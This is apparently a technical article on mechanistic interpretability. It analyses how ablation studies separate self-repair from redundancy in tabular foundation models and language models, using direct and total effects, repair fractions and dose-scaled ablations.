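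The remedy fails when $D$ is close to zero, because the sign of $D$ may be noise. A steering head with $D = 0.05$ and $T = 1.05$ would count as one logit of breakage, and one with $D = -0.05$ and $T = 0.95$ would count as one logit of repair, although the model depends on both in the same way. For such heads, it is better to report $T$ and say that nearly all of it is indirect.

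## Telling repair from redundancy in tabular models

Unlike steering heads, some components have a total effect $T$ near zero, either because later components repair the damage from removing them or because removing them did little damage in the first place. Researchers have disagreed about which is more common in tabular foundation models, the transformers that predict missing labels in tables. Such a model reads a table's labelled and unlabelled rows together. As Google Research's *Introducing TabFM* explains, it can then make predictions for a new table in a single forward pass, without any change to its weights.

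Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, concluded that these models generally repair themselves after losing any layer except the first. An August 2026 study, which sorts its measurements into "redundant", "repaired" and "others", found little evidence of repair on 15 of the same datasets.

### Two readings of a total effect near zero

The August study explains the distinction with a toy model that has an earlier and a later layer. The earlier layer always outputs 1, and the ablation sets this output to 0.

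| Version | $D$ | $T$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repaired | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the later layer can respond, the ablation leaves the output unchanged in both versions. When the later layer is frozen, the ablation lowers the output by 1 in the repaired version but still has no effect in the redundant one, so only $D$ distinguishes them.

In this table, a redundant layer is one whose own contribution was close to zero in the first place. People often call a part redundant because something else can take over its job, but here that would be repair.

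### Recovery after a skipped layer

Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger skipped one layer at a time in six tabular models. Good final performance after a skip could mean either repair or redundancy, so they also trained a separate decoder for each layer to make predictions from that layer's output. They scored the predictions by ROC-AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random row from one class above a random row from the other.

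Skipping a middle or late layer often made performance fall at first and then return almost to its original level. The paper calls this self-repair, and it was clearest in TabPFN(v2). Skipping an early layer usually caused a lasting drop in performance.

The decoders show how much useful information is present at each depth, but not whether later layers changed their behaviour. A drop followed by recovery can occur even if no layer responds to the loss. Suppose each of six layers moves the average scores of the two classes 0.6 standard deviations further apart, whatever the other layers do. For normally distributed scores, the ROC-AUC would be:

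| Measured after layer | Intact model | Layer 3 skipped | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.802 | 0.802 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.898 | 0.802 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.955 | 0.898 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.983 | 0.955 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.983 | 0.01 |

The gap in ROC-AUC nearly disappears, although the classes remain 0.6 standard deviations closer together than in the intact model at every depth from layer 3 on. $D$ and $T$ are both 0.6 when measured in standard deviations, so there is no repair. ROC-AUC appears to recover because it can't go above 1, and each further increase in separation raises it by less.

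Balef and colleagues trained each decoder on the intact model, so after a skip it receives activations unlike those it learned from. Some of the initial drop may come from this mismatch rather than from lost information.

An earlier paper, *Towards Understanding Layer Contributions in Tabular In-Context Learning Models* (2025), found less redundancy in TabPFN(v2) than in the other models it tested. It makes sense that the same model later showed the clearest recovery, because skipping a layer that does almost nothing causes no drop to recover from. But lower redundancy only shows that the skipped layers were doing something, not that other layers responded to their absence.

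### Direct and total effects in four models

The August study measured $D$ and $T$ in four models. LimiX-2M is the smallest, with 2.4 million parameters. TabICL has 27 million, and Google's TabFM has about 1.6 billion in its transformer layers alone. The fourth is Amazon's Mitra, which has had a successor since November (Kong, *Mitra-v2*, 2026).

All 15 datasets have two classes. The study used at most 1,000 labelled rows and 500 test rows from each. It used resample ablation to replace each layer's output. Its score was the correct label's logit minus the wrong label's, which, unlike ROC-AUC, has no upper limit. Each point in the results is one layer on one dataset.

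As in the toy table, a point is redundant if its direct and total effects are both near zero, and repaired if only its total effect $T$ is. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of points with $T$ near zero that are repaired.

| Model | Redundant | Repaired | Repaired, if $T$ is near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2M | 16% | 11% | 41% |
| Mitra | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| TabICL | 41% | 0% | 0% |
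| TabFM | 78% | 2% | 3% |

In three of the models, a total effect near zero almost always meant that the direct effect was near zero too. In LimiX-2M, however, about four in ten of the layers that seemed unimportant from $T$ alone did contribute directly to the answer. The study's overall conclusion that redundancy is more common than repair also holds for this model, but only by a small margin.

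LimiX-2M's low share of redundant points may come from its design. Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *LimiX-2M* that the usual way of feeding numbers into tabular models produces redundant internal representations, and they built the model to avoid this.

### What a cut-off can hide

Sorting points into classes avoids dividing by a small $D$, which can make a fraction misleading. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) corrupted a model's activations, restored the clean ones at a single site and calculated the fraction of the lost accuracy that came back. In some layers of TabICLv2, one type of corruption caused no loss, and the paper set the recovery to 100% by definition. A classification would label these cases as having nothing to recover.

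The disadvantage is that the shares depend on the cut-off. Here are four invented layers for which later components restore about 70% of the loss. A layer counts as redundant if both its direct and total effects are below the cut-off, and as repaired if only the total effect $T$ is.

| $D$ | $T$ | $R/D$ | Cut-off 0.05 | Cut-off 0.1 | Cut-off 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 67% | Redundant | Redundant | Redundant |
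| 0.08 | 0.02 | 75% | Repaired | Redundant | Redundant |
| 0.30 | 0.08 | 73% | Other | Repaired | Redundant |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 70% | Other | Other | Repaired |

Every layer has substantial repair, but only one in four counts as repaired at any of these cut-offs. If later components always restore 70%, then $T = 0.3D$, and a layer counts as repaired only when $D$ is between 1 and 3.3 times the cut-off. A layer below that range looks redundant, and one above it has too much remaining loss to count as repaired. Most of Chinchilla's middle layers could fall into "others" under such a rule.

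A low repaired share is therefore weak evidence against partial repair. The study's plot of $T$ against $D$ is better evidence, because a helpful layer with any amount of repair lies below the line $T = D$, and very few points are below it. The plot is less informative for TabFM, where most points are close to zero on both axes.

The scale of the logits matters as much as the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.1, a layer with $D = 0.08$ and $T = 0.02$ counts as redundant. Doubling all the model's logits gives $D = 0.16$ and $T = 0.04$, so the same layer counts as repaired, although the repair fraction and the predicted labels haven't changed. If TabFM's margins are typically smaller than LimiX-2M's, a common cut-off in logits would by itself make TabFM look more redundant. Dividing both effects by the model's average clean margin would make the comparison fairer, if that average is well above zero.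 Reporting the shares at several cut-offs would also help, as it would with a minimum direct effect.

Averaging can also make a layer look redundant, because each point combines up to 500 test rows. Suppose a layer raises the score for "yes" relative to "no" by 1 logit on every row. Its direct effect is 1 where the answer is "yes" and −1 where it is "no", so the average is zero in a balanced dataset. The layer would count as redundant even though it affects every prediction. Averaging the absolute effects as well would reveal such cases.

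### Redundant layers that still do something

The 78% for TabFM doesn't mean that one could delete most of the model. Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, tested eight tabular models, including TabFM and TabICL. They replaced a run of layers with an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector). Replacing half the layers lowered median ROC-AUC by at most 0.002. With a single layer left, TabFM and TabICL lost only 0.015 to 0.026 on average. But removing the same layers without adding the map reduced most models to chance.

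The missing layers were therefore necessary, though much of what they computed was simple. Resample ablation can fail to detect such computation. If a layer mainly shifts every row's representation into the form the next layer needs, replacing its output with one from another input will have nearly the same effect, and both $D$ and $T$ will be small. Skipping the layer removes the shift as well. This may be one reason why Balef and colleagues, who skipped layers, saw drops where the August study found redundancy.

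The number of layers removed matters too, as it did when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and their backups together. A total effect near zero for each of TabFM's layers is weak evidence of what removing twenty of them would do. On hospital records, Cannistraci and Vogt found that TabFM's representation barely changed direction from one layer to the next after the first few (cosine similarity of at least 0.99). Removing a single layer may have little effect because each layer makes only a small change, even if the layers have a large effect together.

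$D$ and $T$ also cannot detect repair that replaces a layer's indirect effect. Suppose layer 5 has no direct effect, so $D = 0$, but it writes a signal that layer 6 needs in order to add 1 logit to the margin. Layer 8 can supply that logit if layer 6 does not. When the experimenter ablates layer 5, layer 6 contributes 1 logit less and layer 8 contributes 1 more, so $T = 0$. The August study's rule would class layer 5 as redundant, but decoders would show the margin dropping after layer 6 and recovering after layer 8.

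McGrath and colleagues raised a similar possibility for Chinchilla, where later layers might replace both the features that an ablated layer would have supplied and its effect on the logits. They said that finding out would require ablating several layers at once. In the example, one could ablate layer 5 and freeze only layer 8. If the margin then falls by 1, layer 8 had been repairing the damage. Neither tabular study did this, so the August study could be right about direct contributions to the answer, and Balef and colleagues could be right about information that later layers use.

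A further control would test whether later layers respond to what is missing or merely tolerate small disturbances. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) used such a control in an image model by comparing each ablation with meaningless changes of the same size at the same place. Compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

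### The sign of TabICL's slope

The August study also fitted a line for compensation against the direct effect $D$ at each layer and reported the layer with the best fit in each model. $D$ explained almost none of the variance in compensation in LimiX-2M, Mitra or TabFM. In TabICL it explained 58%, with a slope of −0.41. The study compares this with a slope of 0.69 for layer 23 of Chinchilla and treats TabICL's negative slope as evidence against repair.

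Whether that is correct depends on how the study calculated compensation, which it defines in two conflicting ways. The main text defines compensation as $T - D$ and says that repair makes it negative. Full repair would then give a slope of −1, but the study says strong repair should give a slope close to +1. A footnote equates compensation with minus the indirect effect, which is $D - T$ and does give a positive slope under repair.

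| Compensation plotted | Meaning of a slope of −0.41 | Slope of $T$ on $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| $T - D$ | Later layers restore 0.41 logits for each extra logit of $D$ | 0.59 |
| $D - T$ | Later layers lose another 0.41 logits for each extra logit of $D$ | 1.41 |

Measuring both effects as ablated minus clean would not change the slope, because it reverses the sign on both axes. The variance explained does not distinguish the two cases either, since it is 58% in both.

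The study's other results don't settle the question. TabICL had no repaired points, but a layer with 41% repair could easily be in "others", because its total effect would still be more than half its direct effect. The scarcity of points below the line $T = D$ favours the second row of the table, as does the comparison with Chinchilla. However, one layer supplies only 15 points, and partial repair of a harmful layer would put its points above the line. The TabICL result could therefore be the clearest sign of partial repair in the four models or a case where later layers add to the loss.

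With only 15 datasets, one extreme value could also determine the slope. The layer with the best fit is also not necessarily the one with the most repair. Plotting $T$ directly against $D$ for this layer would resolve the sign and show whether a single dataset is responsible.

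## Measuring repair across ablation strengths

Most measurements of repair compare an intact model with one in which the experimenter has replaced a component's whole output. This comparison can't show whether later components respond in proportion to the loss or only once the loss is large enough. The size of the loss also depends on the replacement, which may carry anything from the original signal to its opposite. In October 2026 Ahmad and colleagues argued that every ablation is one point on a scale of strengths, and that the data usually determine which point. They varied the strength deliberately and found that the response of later components changes roughly linearly with it.

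### A scale between two opposite statements

Ahmad and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted, so one might end in "baseball" and the other in "tennis". The facts came from a set of 1,209 that Meng and colleagues released. McGrath and colleagues used the same number of prompts, so their Chinchilla results probably come from the same facts. For each model, Ahmad and colleagues kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model.

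In each model, one or two neurons (the "core") carry the verdict. Replacing their activations with the ones they have on the partner statement cut the margin between the right and wrong verdicts by 53% to 57%.

Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on the statement in question and $a'$ its activation on the partner, with midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$. Setting the activation to some value $v$ then gives a dose of

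$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its clean activation. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint between its activations on the two statements, so it no longer distinguishes them, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner statement's activation. Doses below −1 exaggerate the opposite signal.

Zero and mean ablation use the same value $v$ for every statement, so their dose depends on the pair. Here are two invented pairs for a neuron whose average activation over all statements is 4.

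| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on the true statement | 6 | 5.5 |
| Activation on the false statement | 2 | 4.5 |
| Dose of zero ablation on the true statement | −2 | −10 |
| Dose of mean ablation on the true statement | 0 | −2 |

Neither method reliably gives a dose of 0. Zero ablation does only if the midpoint is zero. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 on average over a balanced set, but pairs whose activations differ only slightly can receive very large doses. On the false statements the signs reverse, so zero ablation gives doses of +2 and +10, which strengthen the neuron's signal for "false".

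In the real data, mean ablation reached doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. On the name task in GPT-2 small, its median dose was close to zero for two of the name movers, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs for L9H6 and 8% for L9H9. Resample ablation from a balanced set of true and false statements gives a dose of roughly +1 or −1, with about equal probability. If the replacements come from unrelated text on which the neuron is nearly inactive, the dose is roughly that of zero ablation plus some noise.

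### How a later unit's contribution changes with the dose

Ahmad and colleagues measure the response of a later unit, such as a neuron or one channel of an attention head, with two interventions. They first set the core neurons to the same dose on both statements of a pair, which moves the two activations by equal amounts in opposite directions. They then copy the later unit's activation from the partner's run into the original statement's run and record how far the margin falls. This drop, $E$, is the unit's contribution at that dose, positive if the unit supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it.

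For doses between −1 and +1, they describe the contribution with a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

The intercept, "own", is the contribution at the midpoint, where the core neurons no longer separate true from false. The gain $\gamma$ is the change in contribution per unit of dose. It is negative for a counterweight, which opposes the core's signal, and positive for a relay, which passes the signal on.

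One counterweight in Mistral has an intercept and a gain of about −0.40 each on true statements.

| Dose | Contribution on the fitted line | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −0.80 | −0.77 |
| −1 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| −3 | 0.79 | 1.09 |
| −5 | 1.59 | 1.49 |
| −7 | 2.39 | 1.44 |

In the intact model, this neuron lowers the margin. As the core's signal weakens, the neuron opposes it less, and by a dose of −1 the neuron has almost no effect. At −3, the core supports the wrong verdict and the neuron supports the right one. The neuron need not have taken on a new role, because it still opposes the core.

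The straight line fails at large doses. At −7 it predicts a contribution of 2.39, but the measured value has levelled off at 1.44. Of the 68 units with a reliable gain, only ten still followed their straight lines at doses below −1, so the linear law covers only doses from −1 to +1.

### How well the line fits

Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict contributions at +½ and −½.

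| Model | Units the core can reach | Reliable gain | Counterweights | Relays | Variance explained at the new doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 17 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 23 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 |
| All four | 81 | 68 | 52 | 16 | – |

Thirteen units had no reliable gain, although six narrowly missed the statistical cutoff. The predictions are good evidence that the response is smooth and nearly proportional, but weaker evidence that it is exactly linear, because the new doses lie between the ones used for fitting. A quadratic curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the straight line's squared error, relative to measurement noise. The curvature was small, though, and including it changed the gains by less than their standard errors.

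Gains also tended to be larger when the core neuron's output direction aligned with the weights through which the later unit reads its input (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models). This suggests that the connection exists before any ablation. However, the alignment doesn't predict the sign of the gain, and it correlates with a unit's effect in the intact model about as well as with the gain.

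The team used the name task to test heads that other researchers had already identified. They took L9H6 and L9H9 as the core and made the partner by swapping the two names in each prompt. Seven of the ten documented heads in later layers followed the law, all as counterweights. The strongest was L10H7, the negative name mover that McDougall and colleagues had studied, with a gain of −0.89, followed by the backup head L11H2 at −0.13.

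This ranking largely agrees with what Vaidyanathan and colleagues found after removing the name movers. L10H7 and L11H2 were also at the top of their ranking, and L10H1, which barely changed in their experiment, has no reliable gain here.

### What a linear response implies for $R$ and $R/D$

Ahmad and colleagues don't calculate the repair difference or the repair fraction. But if the direct and downstream changes are both linear in the ablation strength, it is easy to work out how each measure depends on that strength.

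A neuron writes a fixed vector multiplied by its activation, so its direct effect is proportional to the change in activation. Moving from the clean dose of +1 to a dose of $\lambda$ changes the activation by

$$a - v = (1 - \lambda)\,\frac{a - a'}{2}.$$

With the normalization scale fixed, the direct effect is therefore $D = d(1 - \lambda)$, where $d$ is the direct effect per unit of dose. Let $g$ be the combined change in all later components' direct contributions per unit of dose. If later components oppose the core, $g$ is negative, and lowering the dose raises their contributions. Then

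$$R = -g(1 - \lambda), \qquad T = (d + g)(1 - \lambda), \qquad \frac{R}{D} = -\frac{g}{d}.$$

The dose cancels from the fraction but not from the difference. Intercepts also cancel, because $R$ depends only on changes from the clean run. For $d = 1$ and $g = -0.4$:

| Dose | $D$ | $T$ | $R$ | $R/D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +½ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| −½ | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
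| −1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Replacing a neuron's activation with the one from the opposite statement produces twice as much repair in logits as moving it to the midpoint between the two, even though the model responds by the same rule in both cases. Values of $R$ from two studies are therefore comparable only if the ablations removed similar amounts of direct effect.

An ablation with a dose above +1 strengthens the signal and can raise the score. For pair A, zero ablation gives the false statement a dose of +2, so $D = -1$ and $T = -0.6$. The score rises, but later components cancel 40% of the direct gain. On the true statement the dose is −2, which gives $D = 3$ and $T = 1.8$. The averages over the pair are $D = 1$ and $T = 0.6$, the same as at the midpoint. This agreement depends on the line continuing past ±1, and the Mistral neuron shows that it doesn't always do so.

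Uncontrolled doses can also make a constant repair fraction appear to vary. Suppose the neuron contributes 1 logit to the score at a dose of +1, nothing at 0 and −1 logit at −1. A researcher who uses the original contribution of 1 logit as $D$ would record the same direct effect at every dose. If the total effects are 0, 0.6 and 1.2, repair would then appear to be 100%, 40% and −20%. The correct fraction is undefined at +1, where the replacement removed nothing, and 40% at the other two doses.

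Rushing and Nanda often used this shortcut, but they took their replacements from unrelated text, so their doses probably varied less than this. Differences in dose may explain some of the scatter in their results, but nobody has measured how much.

### Where the fraction changes with the strength of the damage

The closest evidence for a constant fraction comes from the Mistral model before instruction tuning. As the dose went from −1 to −7, the later units restored 24% to 25% of the margin that the ablation destroyed. This percentage is a share of the total loss $T$, not of $D$, and covers only the selected units. If it covered all repair, a constant $R/T$ would also mean a constant $R/D$. Surprisingly, the percentage barely changed even at doses where individual units had stopped following their lines.

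Gupta and colleagues measured $D$ and total repair at several levels of damage and found that the fraction fell in one model but not in another.

| Direct loss from removing name-retrieving heads | Repair fraction in Pythia-410M | Repair fraction in Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 logits | 110% | 24% |
| About 0.8 logits | 108% | 32% |
| Ten strongest heads (at least 1.3 logits) | About 80% | About 29% |

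These comparisons increased the damage by removing more heads, not by varying the ablation strength of the same heads, so they don't directly test the linear model. They also used different sets of prompts. Still, the fall in Pythia-410M has a plausible explanation. Its suppressing heads lower the correct name's lead by about 1.1 logits in the intact model, and almost all of that suppression is gone once the ten strongest heads are removed. Further damage can release little more, so this part of $R$ levels off while $D$ continues to rise.

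Repair also occurs when heads are damaged but still active. In another experiment on Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten name-retrieving heads to 4-bit precision, using deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the correct name's lead fell by only 0.54 logits, so the repair fraction was 68%.

### Why the published gains do not add up to $R$

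There are three reasons not to use the sum of all the later units' gains as $g$.

Each gain comes from total effects, which include a unit's effects through later components. If neuron A affects the output only through neuron B, the same repair appears in the gains of both, so adding the gains counts it twice.

The two-step intervention also changes the dose on both statements, so in the linear model a unit's gain is twice the change in its contribution on one statement. The Mistral neuron's gain of −0.40 therefore corresponds to about 0.2 logits of repair per unit of dose.

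Finally, contributions may interact. In Mistral, moving both core neurons to −1 changed the later units by more than the sum of their separate effects. On the name task, L11H10 had a curved response. When the team also controlled L10H7, which carries much of the core's signal to L11H10, the response became nearly straight and the gain almost quadrupled.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that interactions grow with the distance between the clean and replacement activations, and are negligible where the model is nearly linear between them. The simple formulas for $R$ and $R/D$ should therefore work best for small changes in dose.

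### Whether repair is a standing response

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that later components already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that repair is the reduction in this opposition after an ablation. They present this as a single explanation for repair, which Rushing and Nanda considered noisy and unlikely to have one mechanism.

Varying the ablation strength can rule out some explanations that a full ablation can't. Suppose an earlier component writes $x$, which equals $u$ in the intact model. Here are three ways a later component could respond when the experimenter removes half or all of $x$.

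| Later component's output | Output in the intact model | $R$ when half is removed | $R$ when all is removed | $R/D$ for half, then all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure: $-x$ | $-u$ | $0.5u$ | $u$ | 1, 1 |
| Gradual backup: $u - x$ | 0 | $0.5u$ | $u$ | 1, 1 |
| Switch: 0 if $x = u$, otherwise $u$ | 0 | $u$ | $u$ | 2, 1 |

Erasure, gradual backup and the switch all look identical under full ablation. Removing only half of $x$ exposes the switch, which then restores more than was lost. This test doesn't separate erasure from gradual backup, because both have a gain of −1 and differ only in their output in the intact model.

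The smooth responses in the four language models are good evidence against a simple switch. The many counterweights that oppose the verdict at a dose of +1 are also consistent with erasure. But a component can contribute almost nothing in the intact model and still have a standing gain, if its intercept and gain cancel at +1. The backup head L10H2 may be an example, since it had a small but reliable gain of −0.08 even though Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that it had almost no effect in the intact model.

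It is reasonable to call such a head a counterweight when describing its slope, but the head does take over some of the missing contribution. Gong and colleagues emphasise this takeover, arguing that the circuit in the intact model is not a full explanation, because causal responsibility moves to other components when something disrupts the circuit.

Gupta and colleagues' results also suggest that repair has more than one source. Of the 0.97 logits of repair in GPT-2 XL, weaker suppression supplied only about a third, while other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51 logits. The suppressing heads lowered the correct name's lead by 0.41 logits in the intact model, so removing all of their suppression would have covered less than half of the repair. The other components could also have standing gains, but the experiment didn't vary the ablation strength in a way that would show this.

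The sources of repair differed even between models trained on the same data. For a direct loss of about 0.8 logits, weaker suppression restored 0.583 logits in Pythia-410M, and the other attention heads restored 0.171. In Pythia-1B, suppression became slightly stronger and removed another 0.045 logits, while the other heads restored 1.106. This fits the earlier freezing test if the suppressing heads in Pythia-1B weaken only once the main backup head is frozen.

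These findings are compatible with a standing response if that means only that later components react gradually to changes in their input. They are evidence against the stronger claim that repair always comes from removing opposition that already existed in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues accept that a component would contradict their account if it had near-zero gain in the intact model and became active only under ablation. They also accept that their experiments don't rule out such a component in other settings.

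Their results also don't show that repair is predictable on every prompt. The 65% to 91% of variance explained is for averages over hundreds of pairs, whereas Rushing and Nanda plotted individual tokens. The response of later components could follow a straight line on average and still vary widely from prompt to prompt. The two studies are also hard to compare because Ahmad and colleagues chose units related to truth and falsity on one task, while Rushing and Nanda measured every head on ordinary text. A fair test would vary the ablation strength for the heads that Rushing and Nanda found noisy and fit a separate line for each token.

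### Opposition between neighbouring layers

Patrawala and colleagues found a different kind of standing opposition. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers tended to partly reverse each other without any ablation. The cosine similarity between the vectors they wrote, averaged over about 100,000 tokens, was as low as −0.4 for some pairs. Layers further apart usually wrote unrelated or positively related vectors.

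The pattern develops during pretraining. In OLMo 7B it was missing after 5% of training, began to appear by 21%, and strengthened after that.

When Patrawala et al. removed the earlier layer's output from the next layer's input, the similarity became positive in some layers, so the next layer's output restored part of what was missing. This resembles the change from opposition to support in Ahmad et al.'s counterweights. However, Patrawala et al. warn that full removal puts the model in an unusual state, and that the positive response may be a separate form of self-repair.

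The next layer also opposed only some of the earlier layer's output. It reversed some of the strongest parts almost completely and reinforced others by about half. A single similarity score for the whole vector averages these opposite responses together.

Cosine similarity doesn't measure repair because it compares the directions of whole vectors, whereas $R$ depends on their effect on one score. For example, suppose an earlier layer writes (1, 2) and only the first coordinate affects the score. Cosine similarity would still depend on the second coordinate.

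- If the next layer writes (0, −1), the cosine similarity is −0.89, but the next layer doesn't affect the score at all. If it stops writing this vector after the earlier layer is gone, $D = T = 1$ and there is no repair.
- If the next layer writes (−0.5, 0.25), the cosine similarity is zero, but the next layer cancels half of the earlier layer's effect on the score. If it stops after the earlier layer is gone, $D = 1$, $T = 0.5$ and the repair fraction is 50%.

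Cosine similarity also ignores length, so a tiny correction can have the same value as one that reverses most of the earlier output. A negative value in the intact model doesn't show what the next layer would do after an ablation. A layer that always writes the same opposing vector can produce a negative value, but it repairs nothing because its output doesn't change when the earlier layer is ablated.
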